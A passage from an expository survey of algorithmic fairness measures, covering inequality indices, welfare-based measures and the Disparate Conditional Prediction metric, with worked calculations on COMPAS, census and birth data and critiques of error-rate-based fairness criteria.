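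That 1% depends on how finely one divides people, so it would not support a vendor's claim that race hardly matters. Speicher and colleagues prove that adding a second attribute, such as sex, can never lower the between-group part. If every person formed a separate group, that part would make up the whole index.

### Above zero when group rates are equal

Suppose that half of each of two groups deserves the favourable label, and that the classifier has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20% in both. Every gap between the groups is zero. But a tenth of the population has a benefit of 2 and another tenth has 0, so the index is 0.1, all of it from inequality within groups. Speicher and colleagues intend this. Applicants whom a bank wrongly refuses are worse off than others who deserved the same, even if the bank spreads its mistakes evenly across groups. The index is zero only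 if everybody has the same benefit, which is impossible if the classifier is right about some people and wrong about others.

Unequal base rates can also make the between-group part positive when the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly. If the error rates stay at 20% but only 30% of the second group deserves the favourable label, the mean benefits become 1.00 and 1.08, so the between-group part is above zero. Together with C2's score of zero, this shows that the individual benefit formula does not measure departures from equalized odds. An auditor who wants to measure them has to use the last two rows of the benefit table, which give two indices, much as comparing error rates gives two gaps.

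A much less accurate classifier can also have a lower index. Speicher and colleagues describe a population in which all applicants look identical to the classifier and fewer than half deserve a positive label. If 10% deserve it, rejecting everybody is right 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056. Accepting everybody is right only 10% of the time but gives 0.012, because dividing by a higher mean shrinks the index.

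In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues tested a training method by Zafar and colleagues that narrows the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the constraint tightened, the between-group part of the index fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and the overall index also rose over part of the range. Whether that counts against the method depends on its purpose, and Speicher and colleagues accept that the law, or a wish to redress particular prejudices, may justify looking only at differences between groups.

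### Welfare as well as equality

Heidari, joint first author of that paper, soon proposed different axioms. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares four models that each give benefits to five people. The last two columns show each model's value on the generalized entropy index and on one version of the paper's own measure.

| Model | Benefits | Mean | Index (α = 2) | Welfare (mean of √b) |
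|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everybody | 0.80 | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everybody | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

Moving from A to D makes four people better off and the fifth worse off by 0.02. An inequality index still ranks A as fairer, and it gives A and C the same score, although everybody is better off under C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

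Heidari and colleagues evaluate a model from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", imagining someone who knows they will be one of the five people but not which one. A cautious person would maximize the average of b^α for some α between 0 and 1, where a smaller α means more caution. The table uses α = ½.

This measure keeps anonymity, population invariance and the transfer principle. It drops zero-normalization and adds two axioms. Monotonicity requires welfare to rise if everybody is better off. Independence of unconcerned agents requires that people whose benefits are the same under two models not affect which model ranks higher. Only a family of power functions and the logarithm satisfy these axioms together with continuity and the condition that rescaling all benefits preserves the ranking. When two models have the same mean benefit, the welfare measure ranks them exactly as Atkinson's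 index does, so the new axioms can change the ranking only when the means differ. For five models that Heidari and colleagues trained on COMPAS data, with means between 0.89 and 0.97, the two rankings were identical.

Without zero-normalization, no particular value stands for perfect fairness, so the measure can rank classifiers but cannot show that one is perfectly fair. A drawback of monotonicity is that welfare is highest when everybody receives the favourable label, even if a perfect classifier is available. Heidari and colleagues therefore minimize prediction error subject to a lower bound on welfare. As they raised this bound in the COMPAS experiment, the racial gaps in both error rates shrank to zero, but only as the model approached giving every defendant the favourable label.

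### How gaps behave as the data change

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) check gaps themselves against stated properties. They ask whether the values a gap tends to take depend on the make-up of the data. Their six measures are the gaps in accuracy, selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct).

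Brzezinski and colleagues used synthetic data for their main analysis. Two groups, two true labels and two predicted labels give eight cells, and they generated all 553,270,671 ways of distributing 56 people among those cells. They calculated each gap for every case, then compared the distributions of the gaps at five class balances, with positives making up between 1/28 and 27/28 of the people, and at the same five proportions for the protected group. The six measures fell into three pairs, with similar behavior within each pair.

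| Property | Accuracy; selection rate | True positive rate; false positive rate | Precision; negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every class balance | no | no | no |
| Same distribution at every group proportion | no | yes, apart from undefined values | no |
| Always many distinct values | yes | no | no |
| Symmetrical around zero | yes | yes | no |
| Same distribution if the classes trade sizes | yes | no | no |
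| Same distribution if the groups trade sizes | yes | yes | no |
| Steady chance of a gap of exactly zero | yes | no | no |
| Undefined values | only if a group is empty | common at extreme group proportions or when the relevant class is rare | common at extreme group proportions |

An error-rate gap can make a classifier look perfectly fair because there is almost no data to compare. If each of two groups has only one member whose true label is positive, each group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1. The gap is then −1, 0 or 1, and it is zero in two of the four possible cases.

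The results depend on treating every table as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are mostly wrong. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this as the choice with the fewest assumptions, but it affects the conclusions. For example, the selection-rate gap doesn't use true labels, yet its distribution changes with class balance. When all tables count equally, a selection rate that averages over two large classes is extreme less often than one that depends almost entirely on a single class. Brzezinski and colleagues also acknowledge that a population of 56 may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined.

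They then trained six kinds of classifier to predict incomes above $50,000, using samples of 1,100 people from Adult, a US census dataset, and compared women with men over 50 random splits per sample. The gaps in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable as class balance varied. The gap in true positive rates became erratic when positives were rare, as did the gap in false positive rates when negatives were rare. The two predictive-value gaps were even more erratic. At the lowest setting, high earners made up 1% of the sample, or 11 people, of whom about four were in the test set. With about two per sex, one changed prediction moves a true positive rate by 50 percentage points.

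Instability is a reason to distrust some gaps on some data, but a measure's stability is a poor reason to choose it. The accuracy gap has one of the two best stability records in the table, yet on COMPAS it is only 3.2 points, which makes the tool look almost even-handed.

### Nine candidate properties

The axioms and claims in this literature suggest the following properties, each with a test that a reader can apply to any formula.

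1. Zero only at parity: the value is 0 when the groups' rates are equal and above 0 when they are not.
2. Bounded: no population, however extreme, pushes the value past a fixed maximum.
3. Unchanged when the two outcomes are relabelled: swap "positive" and "negative" in both the true and predicted labels, and recalculate.
4. Unchanged when the population is replicated: copy every person ten times, and recalculate.
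5. Continuous: a tiny change in any rate changes the value only slightly.
6. Rising with the gap: move one group's rate further from the other's, and the value goes up.
7. Sensitive to group size: keep every group's rates, change the groups' shares of the population, and the value changes.
8. Never raised by merging labels: treat two predicted labels as one, and the value stays the same or falls.
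9. On the same scale as error: the value is a share of the population, so it can be compared with the error rate.

Replication and continuity are the least controversial properties. *A Unified Framework* cites the economist Chakravarty's view that continuity is a minimal condition for a fairness measure. Some familiar statistics still fail one of the two. The chi-squared statistic fails replication because replacing each person with ten copies multiplies it by ten, though this does not change Cramér's V. A ratio of rates fails continuity because it jumps when the rate in its denominator reaches zero.

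Requiring a measure to be bounded rules out the ratio of the higher rate to the lower and generalized entropy. If a classifier wrongly denies 99% of people the favourable label and is right about the rest, the generalized entropy index is ½ × (1/0.01 − 1), or 49.5. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, argue that without fixed limits nobody can judge the degree of unfairness or compare rankings objectively.

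Heidari and colleagues reject the first property, and their monotonicity requirement conflicts with the sixth. If a classifier starts treating the better-off group better and keeps treating the other group the same, the gap widens but welfare rises.

Relabelling is contested because a measure based on benefit must specify which outcome is better. That choice can change which of two classifiers ranks as more unfair, as in an example from Speicher and colleagues. Groups A and B contain 70% and 30% of the truly negative people. One classifier has false positive rates of 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, and the other has the reverse. The gap in rates is 0.2 for both, but the between-group indices are 0.06 and 0.04, a difference that Speicher and colleagues present as the advantage of taking group size into account. They assign a benefit of 1 to true negatives and 0 to false positives. But a false positive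 may be a person who receives an undeserved loan, which is the best outcome on the scale they use for individuals. If false positives are assigned 1 and true negatives 0, the indices are 0.008 and 0.010, and the second classifier ranks as more unfair.

Sensitivity to group size has critics too. With two groups and a given mean benefit, the between-group index is proportional to w(1 − w), where w is one group's share. The same gap therefore counts about 1/25 as much when the minority is 1% of the population as when the groups are equal in size. Schumacher and colleagues want a ranking measure to have the same best and worst possible values at all group proportions, because otherwise scores from different populations are hard to compare. None of the metrics they tested for this met the condition.

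Sabato and Yom-Tov claim properties 1, 2 and 9 for DCP, and Sabato and colleagues add property 8. Measures based on gaps or ratios can satisfy the requirement on merging labels. Merging cannot raise the sum of absolute gaps, since |x + y| is never more than |x| + |y|, and it cannot raise the largest ratio. It can, however, raise an average over labels. If the gaps on three predicted labels are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, their average size is 0.2, and merging the last two labels raises it to 0.3.

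The ninth property implies the seventh. If the value is the share of the population that a classifier treats differently, a group that makes up 1% of the population can add at most one percentage point, however badly the classifier treats its members. A measure on the scale of error therefore cannot also meet Schumacher and colleagues' requirement that the extremes be the same at every group proportion.

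## Unfairness as a fraction of the population

Disparate Conditional Prediction (DCP) is the smallest share of the population whose predictions must come from something other than one common pattern of treatment. Like an error rate, it is a fraction of the population. *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2020) introduced it for binary classifiers under the name "unfairness". Sabato and colleagues extended it to classifiers with more than two labels in 2025. The August 2026 paper by Sabato and Yom-Tov gives a fuller derivation for the binary case.

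### A common baseline and a deviation

When groups have different confusion matrices, one can still describe most of the predictions with a single matrix, the baseline, and attribute the rest to something specific to each group. Take the members of group g whose true label is y. Suppose that a share η of them receive predictions from a distribution of their own, which Sabato and Yom-Tov call the "nuisance" distribution, while the others receive predictions from the baseline. Then

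observed predictions = (1 − η) × baseline + η × deviation

Statisticians call this a mixture. For a given true label, the baseline is the same in every group. The deviation can be any distribution and can differ between groups.

Nobody observes the split, and many splits fit the same data. (Setting η to 1 for everyone always works.) DCP uses the split with the smallest total:

DCP = min Σ m_gy × η_gy

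The sum runs over all groups and true labels, and m_gy is the mass of group g with true label y. The minimum is over all baselines and deviations that together reproduce the observed confusion matrices. If equalized odds holds, the groups' shared matrix serves as the baseline and every η is zero. Otherwise, at least one η is positive for any baseline.

The definition therefore resolves uncertainty in the classifier's favor. The mixture describes only the classifier's predictions, not how the program works, so a classifier that applies one formula to everybody can have a positive DCP.

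### How many people must deviate

With two labels, each row of the confusion matrix comes down to one error rate. Let a be the baseline's error rate for some true label, b the group's observed rate, and β the error rate among the people who deviate. The mixture becomes

b = (1 − η)a + ηβ

Suppose the group's rate is below the baseline. The deviating people have to pull the rate down, and the fewest are needed if the classifier is right about all of them, so β = 0. This leaves b = (1 − η)a, and η = 1 − b/a. If the group's rate is above the baseline, the fewest are needed if the classifier is wrong about all of them, so β = 1. Subtracting both sides from 1 then gives 1 − b = (1 − η)(1 − a). The smallest possible share is therefore

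η(a, b) = 1 − b/a, if b is below a

η(a, b) = 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a), if b is above a

and zero if the two rates are equal.

The function gives very different values for rates below and above the baseline. Suppose the baseline false negative rate is 10%. In a group with a rate of 5%, half of the actual positives must deviate, since 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. In a group with a rate of 15%, only 1 − 0.85/0.90, or 5.6%, must deviate. Both groups are five points from the baseline, but the share that must deviate is nine times as large in the first.

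DCP passes the relabelling test because replacing both error rates with the corresponding rates of correct prediction leaves η unchanged: η(a, b) = η(1 − a, 1 − b). However, η is discontinuous at the edges of its domain. If a group never makes a certain error, η is 0 when the baseline never makes it either, but 1 when the baseline makes it even once in a million cases, because an error-free group cannot take any of its predictions from a baseline that sometimes errs. In the binary case, this does not make DCP discontinuous, because the minimization can always take the lowest observed rate as the baseline.

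### Finding the best baseline

The baseline false positive rate affects only the truly negative people, and the baseline false negative rate only the truly positive ones, so each can be chosen separately. For one true label, the quantity to minimize is

total(a) = Σ m_g × η(a, b_g)

where the sum is over the groups. In principle a could be any number from 0 to 1, but only a handful of values need checking. For a fixed b, the curve of η against a is concave both to the left of b and to the right of it, which means that it bends downwards like an arch. Between two neighbouring observed rates, no group's curve has its break, so the total is a sum of arches and is itself an arch. The lowest point of an arch is at one of its ends. The best baseline is therefore one of the observed rates, or 0, or 1.

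The baselines 0 and 1 don't need to be tried, because some observed rate always does at least as well. If r is the lowest rate in any group, moving the baseline from 0 to r changes each group's deviating share from b to (b − r)/(1 − r), which is never larger. The same argument applies to 1. An audit across the 50 US states therefore needs to try at most 50 baselines for each true label, and the result is exact.

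### The DCP of COMPAS

The COMPAS counts give the following results for defendants without a new arrest. The last column is the sum of the two groups' deviating shares, each multiplied by the group's mass.

| Baseline false positive rate | Black defendants deviating | White defendants deviating | Share of all defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.85% | 23.45% | 18.76% |
| 23.45% (white rate) | 27.95% | 0 | 8.16% |
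| 44.85% (Black rate) | 0 | 47.70% | 11.54% |
| 1 | 55.15% | 76.55% | 34.62% |

The white rate is the best baseline. Black defendants have a higher rate, so the second branch of the function applies. It gives 1 − 0.552/0.765, or about 0.280, and multiplying by their mass of 0.292 gives 0.082.

For defendants with a new arrest, the baseline is a false negative rate.

| Baseline false negative rate | Black defendants deviating | White defendants deviating | Share of all defendants |
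|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.99% | 47.72% | 16.15% |
| 27.99% (Black rate) | 0 | 27.41% | 4.30% |
| 47.72% (white rate) | 41.36% | 0 | 12.78% |
| 1 | 72.01% | 52.28% | 30.47% |

Here the Black rate gives the minimum. The white rate is higher, so the share is 1 − 0.523/0.720, about 0.274, and multiplying it by 0.157 gives 0.043. The two minima add up to a DCP of 12.46%.

About 502 Black defendants without a new arrest and about 265 white defendants with one deviate. The classifier is wrong about everyone in the deviating part, so all of the 502 have a higher-risk rating and all of the 265 have a low-risk rating. Removing the 502 from the data leaves 1,293 Black defendants without a new arrest, of whom 303 have a higher-risk rating. That is 23.45%, the same as the white rate. DCP is therefore the smallest share of the population that must be removed for the rest to satisfy equalized odds.

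Fewer than 502 ratings would change. The baseline gives a higher-risk rating to 23.45% of people without a new arrest, so it would have given about 118 of the 502 the same rating. Under the definition of DCP, a person is "treated differently" if their prediction comes from a different distribution, even if the label is the same.

The baseline takes its false positive rate from white defendants and its false negative rate from Black defendants. Neither group has this pair of rates, which gives higher accuracy than either group's own. The baseline rate need not come from the larger group. Black defendants outnumber white defendants among those without a new arrest, yet explaining the gap takes fewer people when the white rate is the baseline. When rates are below one half, the minimization tends to favour the lower one, because explaining a rate above the baseline takes fewer people than explaining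 one below it. Sabato and Yom-Tov describe the baseline as the classifier's "ideally fair" behaviour, but it is ideal only in the sense that everyone with the same true label would face the same rates. It is the result of a minimization, and an auditor might have good reasons to prefer another standard.

### An older index with the same formula

Statisticians had used the same construction for decades. *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods* (Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay, 1994) uses it to measure how badly a statistical model fits a table of counts. The paper treats the population as a mixture of a part that follows the model exactly and a part with no restrictions. Its index is the smallest possible size of the unrestricted part, the "fraction of the population intrinsically outside the model".

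One of their examples tests whether hair colour is independent of eye colour among 592 people, and another tests whether family size is independent of income in a table of 25,263 cases. The index is 29.8% for the first table and 10.4% for the second, so the first is further from independence by this measure. The chi-squared statistic is higher for the second table (569, compared with 138 for the first), mainly because the sample is so large.

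Rudas and Zwick (1997), in *Estimating the Importance of Differential Item Functioning*, applied the index to the fairness of exam questions. A question is suspect if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their demographic group. They simulated two groups of 500 people answering a question that was somewhat harder for one group at the same level of ability, and estimated that about 7% of the population would have to be left out for the difference to disappear.

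Replace ability with the true label, and the answer with the prediction, and their condition for a fair question becomes equalized odds. Their index then equals DCP. They also give a closed formula for two groups and two possible answers, which provides an independent check on the COMPAS calculation. For each true label, one computes the odds ratio between the groups, arranged so that it is above 1, and takes the smaller of the two counts in its numerator. The number of people to remove is

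smaller count × (1 − 1/odds ratio)

For defendants without a new arrest, the odds ratio is (805 × 1,139)/(990 × 349), or 2.654. The smaller count in the numerator is 805, so the number to remove is 805 × (1 − 1/2.654), about 502. For defendants with a new arrest, the odds ratio is (1,369 × 461)/(532 × 505), or 2.349, and the number to remove is 461 × (1 − 1/2.349), about 265. Adding the unrounded figures and dividing by 6,150 gives 12.46% again.

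The 2025 DCP paper cites neither of these works. The basic measure existed before it was applied to classifiers, but the later papers add a fast exact method for any number of groups when there are two labels, bounds for classifiers with more labels, and bounds for an auditor who does not have the confusion matrices.

### The argument for DCP

A DCP of 12% means that at least 12% of the population falls outside any common treatment. Sabato and colleagues base their argument for the measure on this meaning and attribute its other advantages to it.

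A population fraction always lies between 0 and 1, whereas ratios have no upper limit. Calmon and colleagues warned against using their own ratio constraint when one of the rates is very small.

DCP also handles many groups without further decisions. Gaps and ratios compare two groups at a time, so fifty states form 1,225 pairs, each with two error rates. Sabato and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how to combine the results. DCP compares every group with the same baseline and weights each result by the group's share of the population.

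The shared scale also lets an auditor combine unfairness with error. Sabato and Yom-Tov define the discrepancy of a classifier as

discrepancy = β × DCP + (1 − β) × error

where β, between 0 and 1, reflects how much it costs to treat someone unfairly relative to misclassifying someone. The COMPAS error rate for Black and white defendants together is 34.91%, so with equal costs the discrepancy is 23.7%.

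DCP can never exceed the error rate, because it is the minimum over all baselines, and one possible baseline is a classifier that makes no mistakes. Everyone whom the real classifier mislabels deviates from that baseline, so the total is the error rate. In the COMPAS tables, the rows for a baseline of 0 give 18.76% and 16.15%, which add up to the error rate of 34.91%. A classifier that is wrong about 2% of people therefore has a DCP of at most 2%, even if all of its mistakes fall on one small group.

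Sabato and colleagues object that if some labels are very rare, a measure built from absolute differences will be close to zero for every reasonable classifier, and therefore uninformative to an auditor. By contrast, they say their measure would be high for a rare disease that doctors or programs misdiagnose twice as often in one group as in another. Both claims need testing, because a gap in false negative rates does not shrink as positives become rare, whereas DCP multiplies each deviating share by its mass.

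In 2025 Sabato and colleagues added that differences and ratios can fail to distinguish between classifiers with different degrees of bias. The largest gap has this weakness because it is the same whether one state out of fifty differs from the others or twenty-five do, whereas DCP usually rises with the number of people in the states that differ.

Sabato and Yom-Tov also argue that, because DCP is a share of the population, inaccurate data within ε of the true population should give a DCP within ε of the true value. This is nearly right for mistakes in group sizes. If every group's share is accurate to within ε, DCP is off by at most ε times the number of groups. But the claim can fail badly for mistakes in error rates. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population of truly negative people and group B makes up 10%, and an auditor records a false positive rate of 10% for both, so that DCP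 is zero. If B's true rate is 5%, the auditor has the wrong prediction for only 0.5% of the population, but the true DCP is 4.7%. The baseline that minimizes DCP is now 5%, and 1 − 0.90/0.95, or 5.3%, of group A must deviate from it.

Rudas and colleagues identified a related problem in their own index. The estimate tends to be too high when the true value is small, because a finite sample will almost always depart slightly from the model even if the model holds exactly in the population.

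### More than two labels

For classifiers with several labels, Sabato and colleagues use multiclass equalized odds, which requires that, for each true label, the classifier predicts each label at the same rate in all groups. The criterion therefore treats different errors on the same true label separately. For example, mistaking a heart attack for an anxiety attack may leave the patient without care, while mistaking it for a stroke may only delay the right care.

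Their 2022 paper considers a weaker version that compares only how often each group receives one chosen label. They reject it as a general definition because it gives that label special status, which equalized odds was never meant to do. This problem does not arise with two labels, since the rate for one determines the rate for the other.

An auditor may still decide that some mistakes are equivalent. In vote prediction, for example, confusing two similar parties may not matter. The auditor can merge those two predicted labels before calculating DCP, and Sabato and colleagues prove that merging never raises the result. If a mixture of baseline and deviation reproduces the original predictions, merging the same labels in all three distributions gives a mixture that reproduces the merged predictions with the same deviating share. The minimum share after merging therefore cannot be higher than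 before.

To calculate multiclass DCP, one needs the smallest deviating share when the baseline for a true label is a list of shares, one for each predicted label, adding up to 1. Write a_z for the baseline's share of predicted label z and b_z for the group's. The baseline part of the mixture contributes (1 − η)a_z, and this cannot exceed b_z, because the deviating part cannot contribute a negative number of predictions. So η must be at least 1 − b_z/a_z for every label, and the label with the lowest ratio of b_z to a_z decides. The theorem in the 2025 paper expresses this with the same function as before:

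DCP = Σ_y min_a Σ_g m_gy × max_z η(a_z, b_gz)

For each true label y, the baseline is the row a that minimizes the total. Each group's contribution to that total depends on the predicted label where the group differs most from the baseline.

A constructed example shows why this is harder than the binary problem. Two groups of equal size contain only patients with heart attacks.

| | Heart attack | Stroke | Anxiety attack |
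|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Group B | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Best baseline | 88.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

If A's own row is the baseline, B's share of stroke diagnoses is a third of the baseline share, so two thirds of B must deviate, which is 33.3% of all patients. Using B's row as the baseline gives the same percentage. With the baseline in the last row, only a tenth of each group must deviate, namely the extra patients with a stroke diagnosis in A and the extra patients with an anxiety diagnosis in B, so DCP is 10%. Neither group's own row matches this baseline, so trying only the observed rows would not have found it.

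With k labels, the function must be minimized over k linked numbers, and it has kinks and many local minima. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient exact method and say, without proof, that the problem may be computationally intractable. They calculate a lower and an upper bound instead.

The lower bound comes from dropping the requirement that the baseline shares add up to 1 and considering one predicted label at a time. Each of these simpler problems has the binary form, so it has an exact solution, and the bound uses the largest value for each true label. In the heart-attack example, heart attack contributes nothing because both groups have the same rate. Stroke and anxiety each give 0.5 × (1 − 0.85/0.95), or 5.3%. The bound is valid but only about half of the true value, because it counts one of these two disparities instead of adding them.

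Any baseline gives an upper bound, so the task is to find one that makes the bound small. Sabato and colleagues first merge all predicted labels except one and solve the resulting binary problem. They then separate the merged labels one by one, choosing the best split each time while keeping earlier choices fixed. The result depends on the order, so they try ten random orders. Starting from the best result, they repeatedly replace the curves with straight lines near the current baseline, solve the resulting linear problem and move towards its solution. The procedure stops when it finds no improvement nearby, which may not be at the overall minimum.

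### Results on census and birth records

Sabato and colleagues tested the bounds on classifiers they trained on a US Census dataset, each to predict one attribute with three to ten possible values. The protected attribute was the state where a person worked. They used decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar past cases, and small neural networks. To judge the bounds, they divided the best upper bound by the lower bound, so a ratio of 1 means DCP is known exactly.

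For the 15 decision trees the ratio runs from 1.00 to 2.85. These four show the range of results:

| Number of labels | Error rate | Lower bound on DCP | Upper bound on DCP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.85% | 1.85% | 1.85% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 11.74% | 5.39% | 7.65% | 1.42 |
| 8 | 22.61% | 8.29% | 23.61% | 2.85 |
| 9 | 21.54% | 5.03% | 6.17% | 1.23 |

Sabato and colleagues describe the ratio as close to 1.00 in most cases, but eight of the 15 decision trees have ratios of at least 1.21, while the other seven have a ratio of 1.00. The ratios run from 1.21 to 2.59 for the nearest-neighbour classifiers and from 1.02 to 2.60 for the neural networks. A high ratio does not always matter, since one neural network with a ratio of 2.45 has a DCP of only one or two hundredths of a percent. It matters more for the tree with eight labels, where the bounds on the share of the population that deviates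 run from about a twelfth to nearly a quarter.

DCP can never exceed the error rate. In the first row the two are equal, so no baseline does better than a perfect classifier, and every mistake counts as a deviation. In the third row the upper bound on DCP is higher than the error rate, as it is for another tree, with an error rate of 3.36% and an upper bound of 3.81%. If the error rates and the confusion matrices come from the same data, an auditor can replace both upper bounds with the corresponding error rates, which lowers the largest ratio from 2.85 to 2.73.

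The average of the groups' confusion matrices works poorly as a baseline, though it is the most obvious choice. For the tree with an error rate of 1.85%, it gives an upper bound of 59.64%. If a group has no mistakes of a certain kind and the average includes some, none of the group's predictions can be attributed to the baseline, so the whole group counts as deviating from it. The full procedure gave or tied for the best upper bound in all but one of the experiments.

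The second dataset covers about 3.8 million births in the United States in 2017. Sabato and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict which of five types of delivery each birth would be, using only facts known before labour. The error rates were 30.8% for the decision tree, 24.6% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 22.4% for the neural network. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on DCP for four protected attributes, or a single figure where the two are the same.

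| Protected attribute | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth attendant | 1.91–2.08% | 1.80–1.82% | 1.03–1.04% |
| Father's race | 0.92–1.28% | 1.17–1.18% | 0.67% |
| Mother's race | 0.65–1.12% | 0.61–0.62% | 0.58% |
| Payer | 1.74–1.89% | 1.73–1.75% | 1.21% |

The bounds are much tighter here. The widest, for the decision tree and the mother's race, has a ratio of 1.71. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 1.58, but its table shows 1.71.) All three classifiers make many mistakes, yet a common baseline accounts for about 98% or more of their predictions, whichever attribute defines the groups.

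The neural network has the lowest DCP for every attribute and the lowest error rate. The nearest-neighbour classifier does better than the decision tree when the birth attendant defines the groups, because its upper bound is below the tree's lower bound. For the father's race, its range lies entirely inside the tree's, so we cannot tell from the bounds which is less fair.

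## The view that group rates cannot measure unfairness

Gaps, ratios and DCP all use the rates in the groups' confusion matrices. Some critics argue that no formula can turn these rates into a measure of unfairness, because they are the wrong evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the best-known version of this argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extended it in a longer paper with the same title (2023).

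### One threshold, different error rates

Suppose a judge knows exactly how likely each defendant is to commit a violent crime if released. If detaining someone does harm c and preventing a crime brings benefit b, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is above c/b. A judge who would detain four people to prevent one crime has a threshold of 25%. Applying one threshold to everybody treats equally risky people alike, which Corbett-Davies and Goel consider close to what law and economics usually mean by fairness.

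Using one threshold for everyone usually produces unequal error rates between groups. In a constructed example, a lender knows each applicant's risk of default and rejects those whose risk is above 50%, with rejection counted as the positive prediction. There are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and each applicant's risk is either 60% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, rejected: would default | 300 | 120 |
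| 60% risk, rejected: would repay | 200 | 80 |
| 20% risk, accepted: would default | 100 | 160 |
| 20% risk, accepted: would repay | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33.3% | 80/720 = 11.1% |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25.0% | 160/280 = 57.1% |

The lender ignores group membership, and a rejected applicant has the same risk in both groups. But the false positive rate is three times as high in group A as in group B, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. 150 of A's repayers and 120 of B's defaulters count as deviating. That is 270 of 2,000 people, so DCP is 13.5%, slightly more than for COMPAS.

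The gap arises because more of A's repayers are high-risk. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone with the same true label, including people far from the threshold.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues find the same pattern in a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ by 12 points. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But some Asian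 Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no policy that maximizes benefit satisfies demographic parity or equalizes false positive rates.

The 2018 paper makes a similar calculation for violent reoffending in Broward County. It starts from a common threshold of 25%, and the optimal thresholds for equalizing false positive rates are 17% and 31%. The paper assigns the lower threshold to Black defendants, apparently by mistake, because it then concludes that white defendants would face the stricter standard. It adds that overly lenient release decisions would harm Black communities if most violent crime occurs within a community.

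This argument holds only if risk estimates are accurate and errors are equally harmful whoever they affect. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that either assumption can fail. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, a model trained on arrests overstates Black defendants' risk. Detention might also do more harm to society when the defendant is Black, which could justify separate thresholds.

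### Equal rates can mislead too

Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a less accurate model can have more equal error rates. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Their Broward model has an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information about Black defendants does not explain their higher false positive rate. They then blurred the model by giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, close to the 0.5 of a score with no information. The Black defendants the blurred model would detain are no longer the riskiest ones.

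A group's false positive rate can also fall because more low-risk people enter the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws, mainly against Black people with a low risk of violence, whom judges then release. With the COMPAS counts, prosecuting 1,000 more Black defendants who are rated low-risk and have no new arrest would reduce the Black false positive rate from 44.9% to 28.8%, without changing the rating of anyone already in the data. The gap would shrink from 21.4 points to 5.3, and DCP from 12.5% to 6.4%.

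*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines how the reason for a difference between groups affects the rates. Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same risk in every group, but the groups have different mixes of features, as in the lending example. Under label shift, base rates differ, but people with the same true label have the same mix of features in every group. Of the settings studied, only label shift guarantees that a classifier that ignores group membership satisfies equalized odds, and this holds for bad classifiers as well as good ones. The best possible prediction for each group does not guarantee equal error rates in any of the settings.

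Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual rates. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group's mix of some characteristic, then compares the classifier's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. Reweighting the lender's 2,000 applicants to match A's even split between the two risk levels gives a false positive rate of 33.3%, the same as A's, so the difference in risk accounts for the whole gap. In tests on US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in features explained more of the variation in performance across racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting income than for one predicting public health insurance.

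A serious weakness of this comparison is that, under covariate shift, any classifier that ignores group membership passes if the auditor controls for the features it uses. It passes even if it predicts badly for a minority because the training data included few of that group's members. If the data do not represent the population, both the usual comparison and the controlled one may be invalid without assumptions about how the bias arose.

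### Two philosophical arguments

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ between groups without any unfairness, even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people whose coins have a 60% chance and 10 whose coins have a 40% chance. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%.

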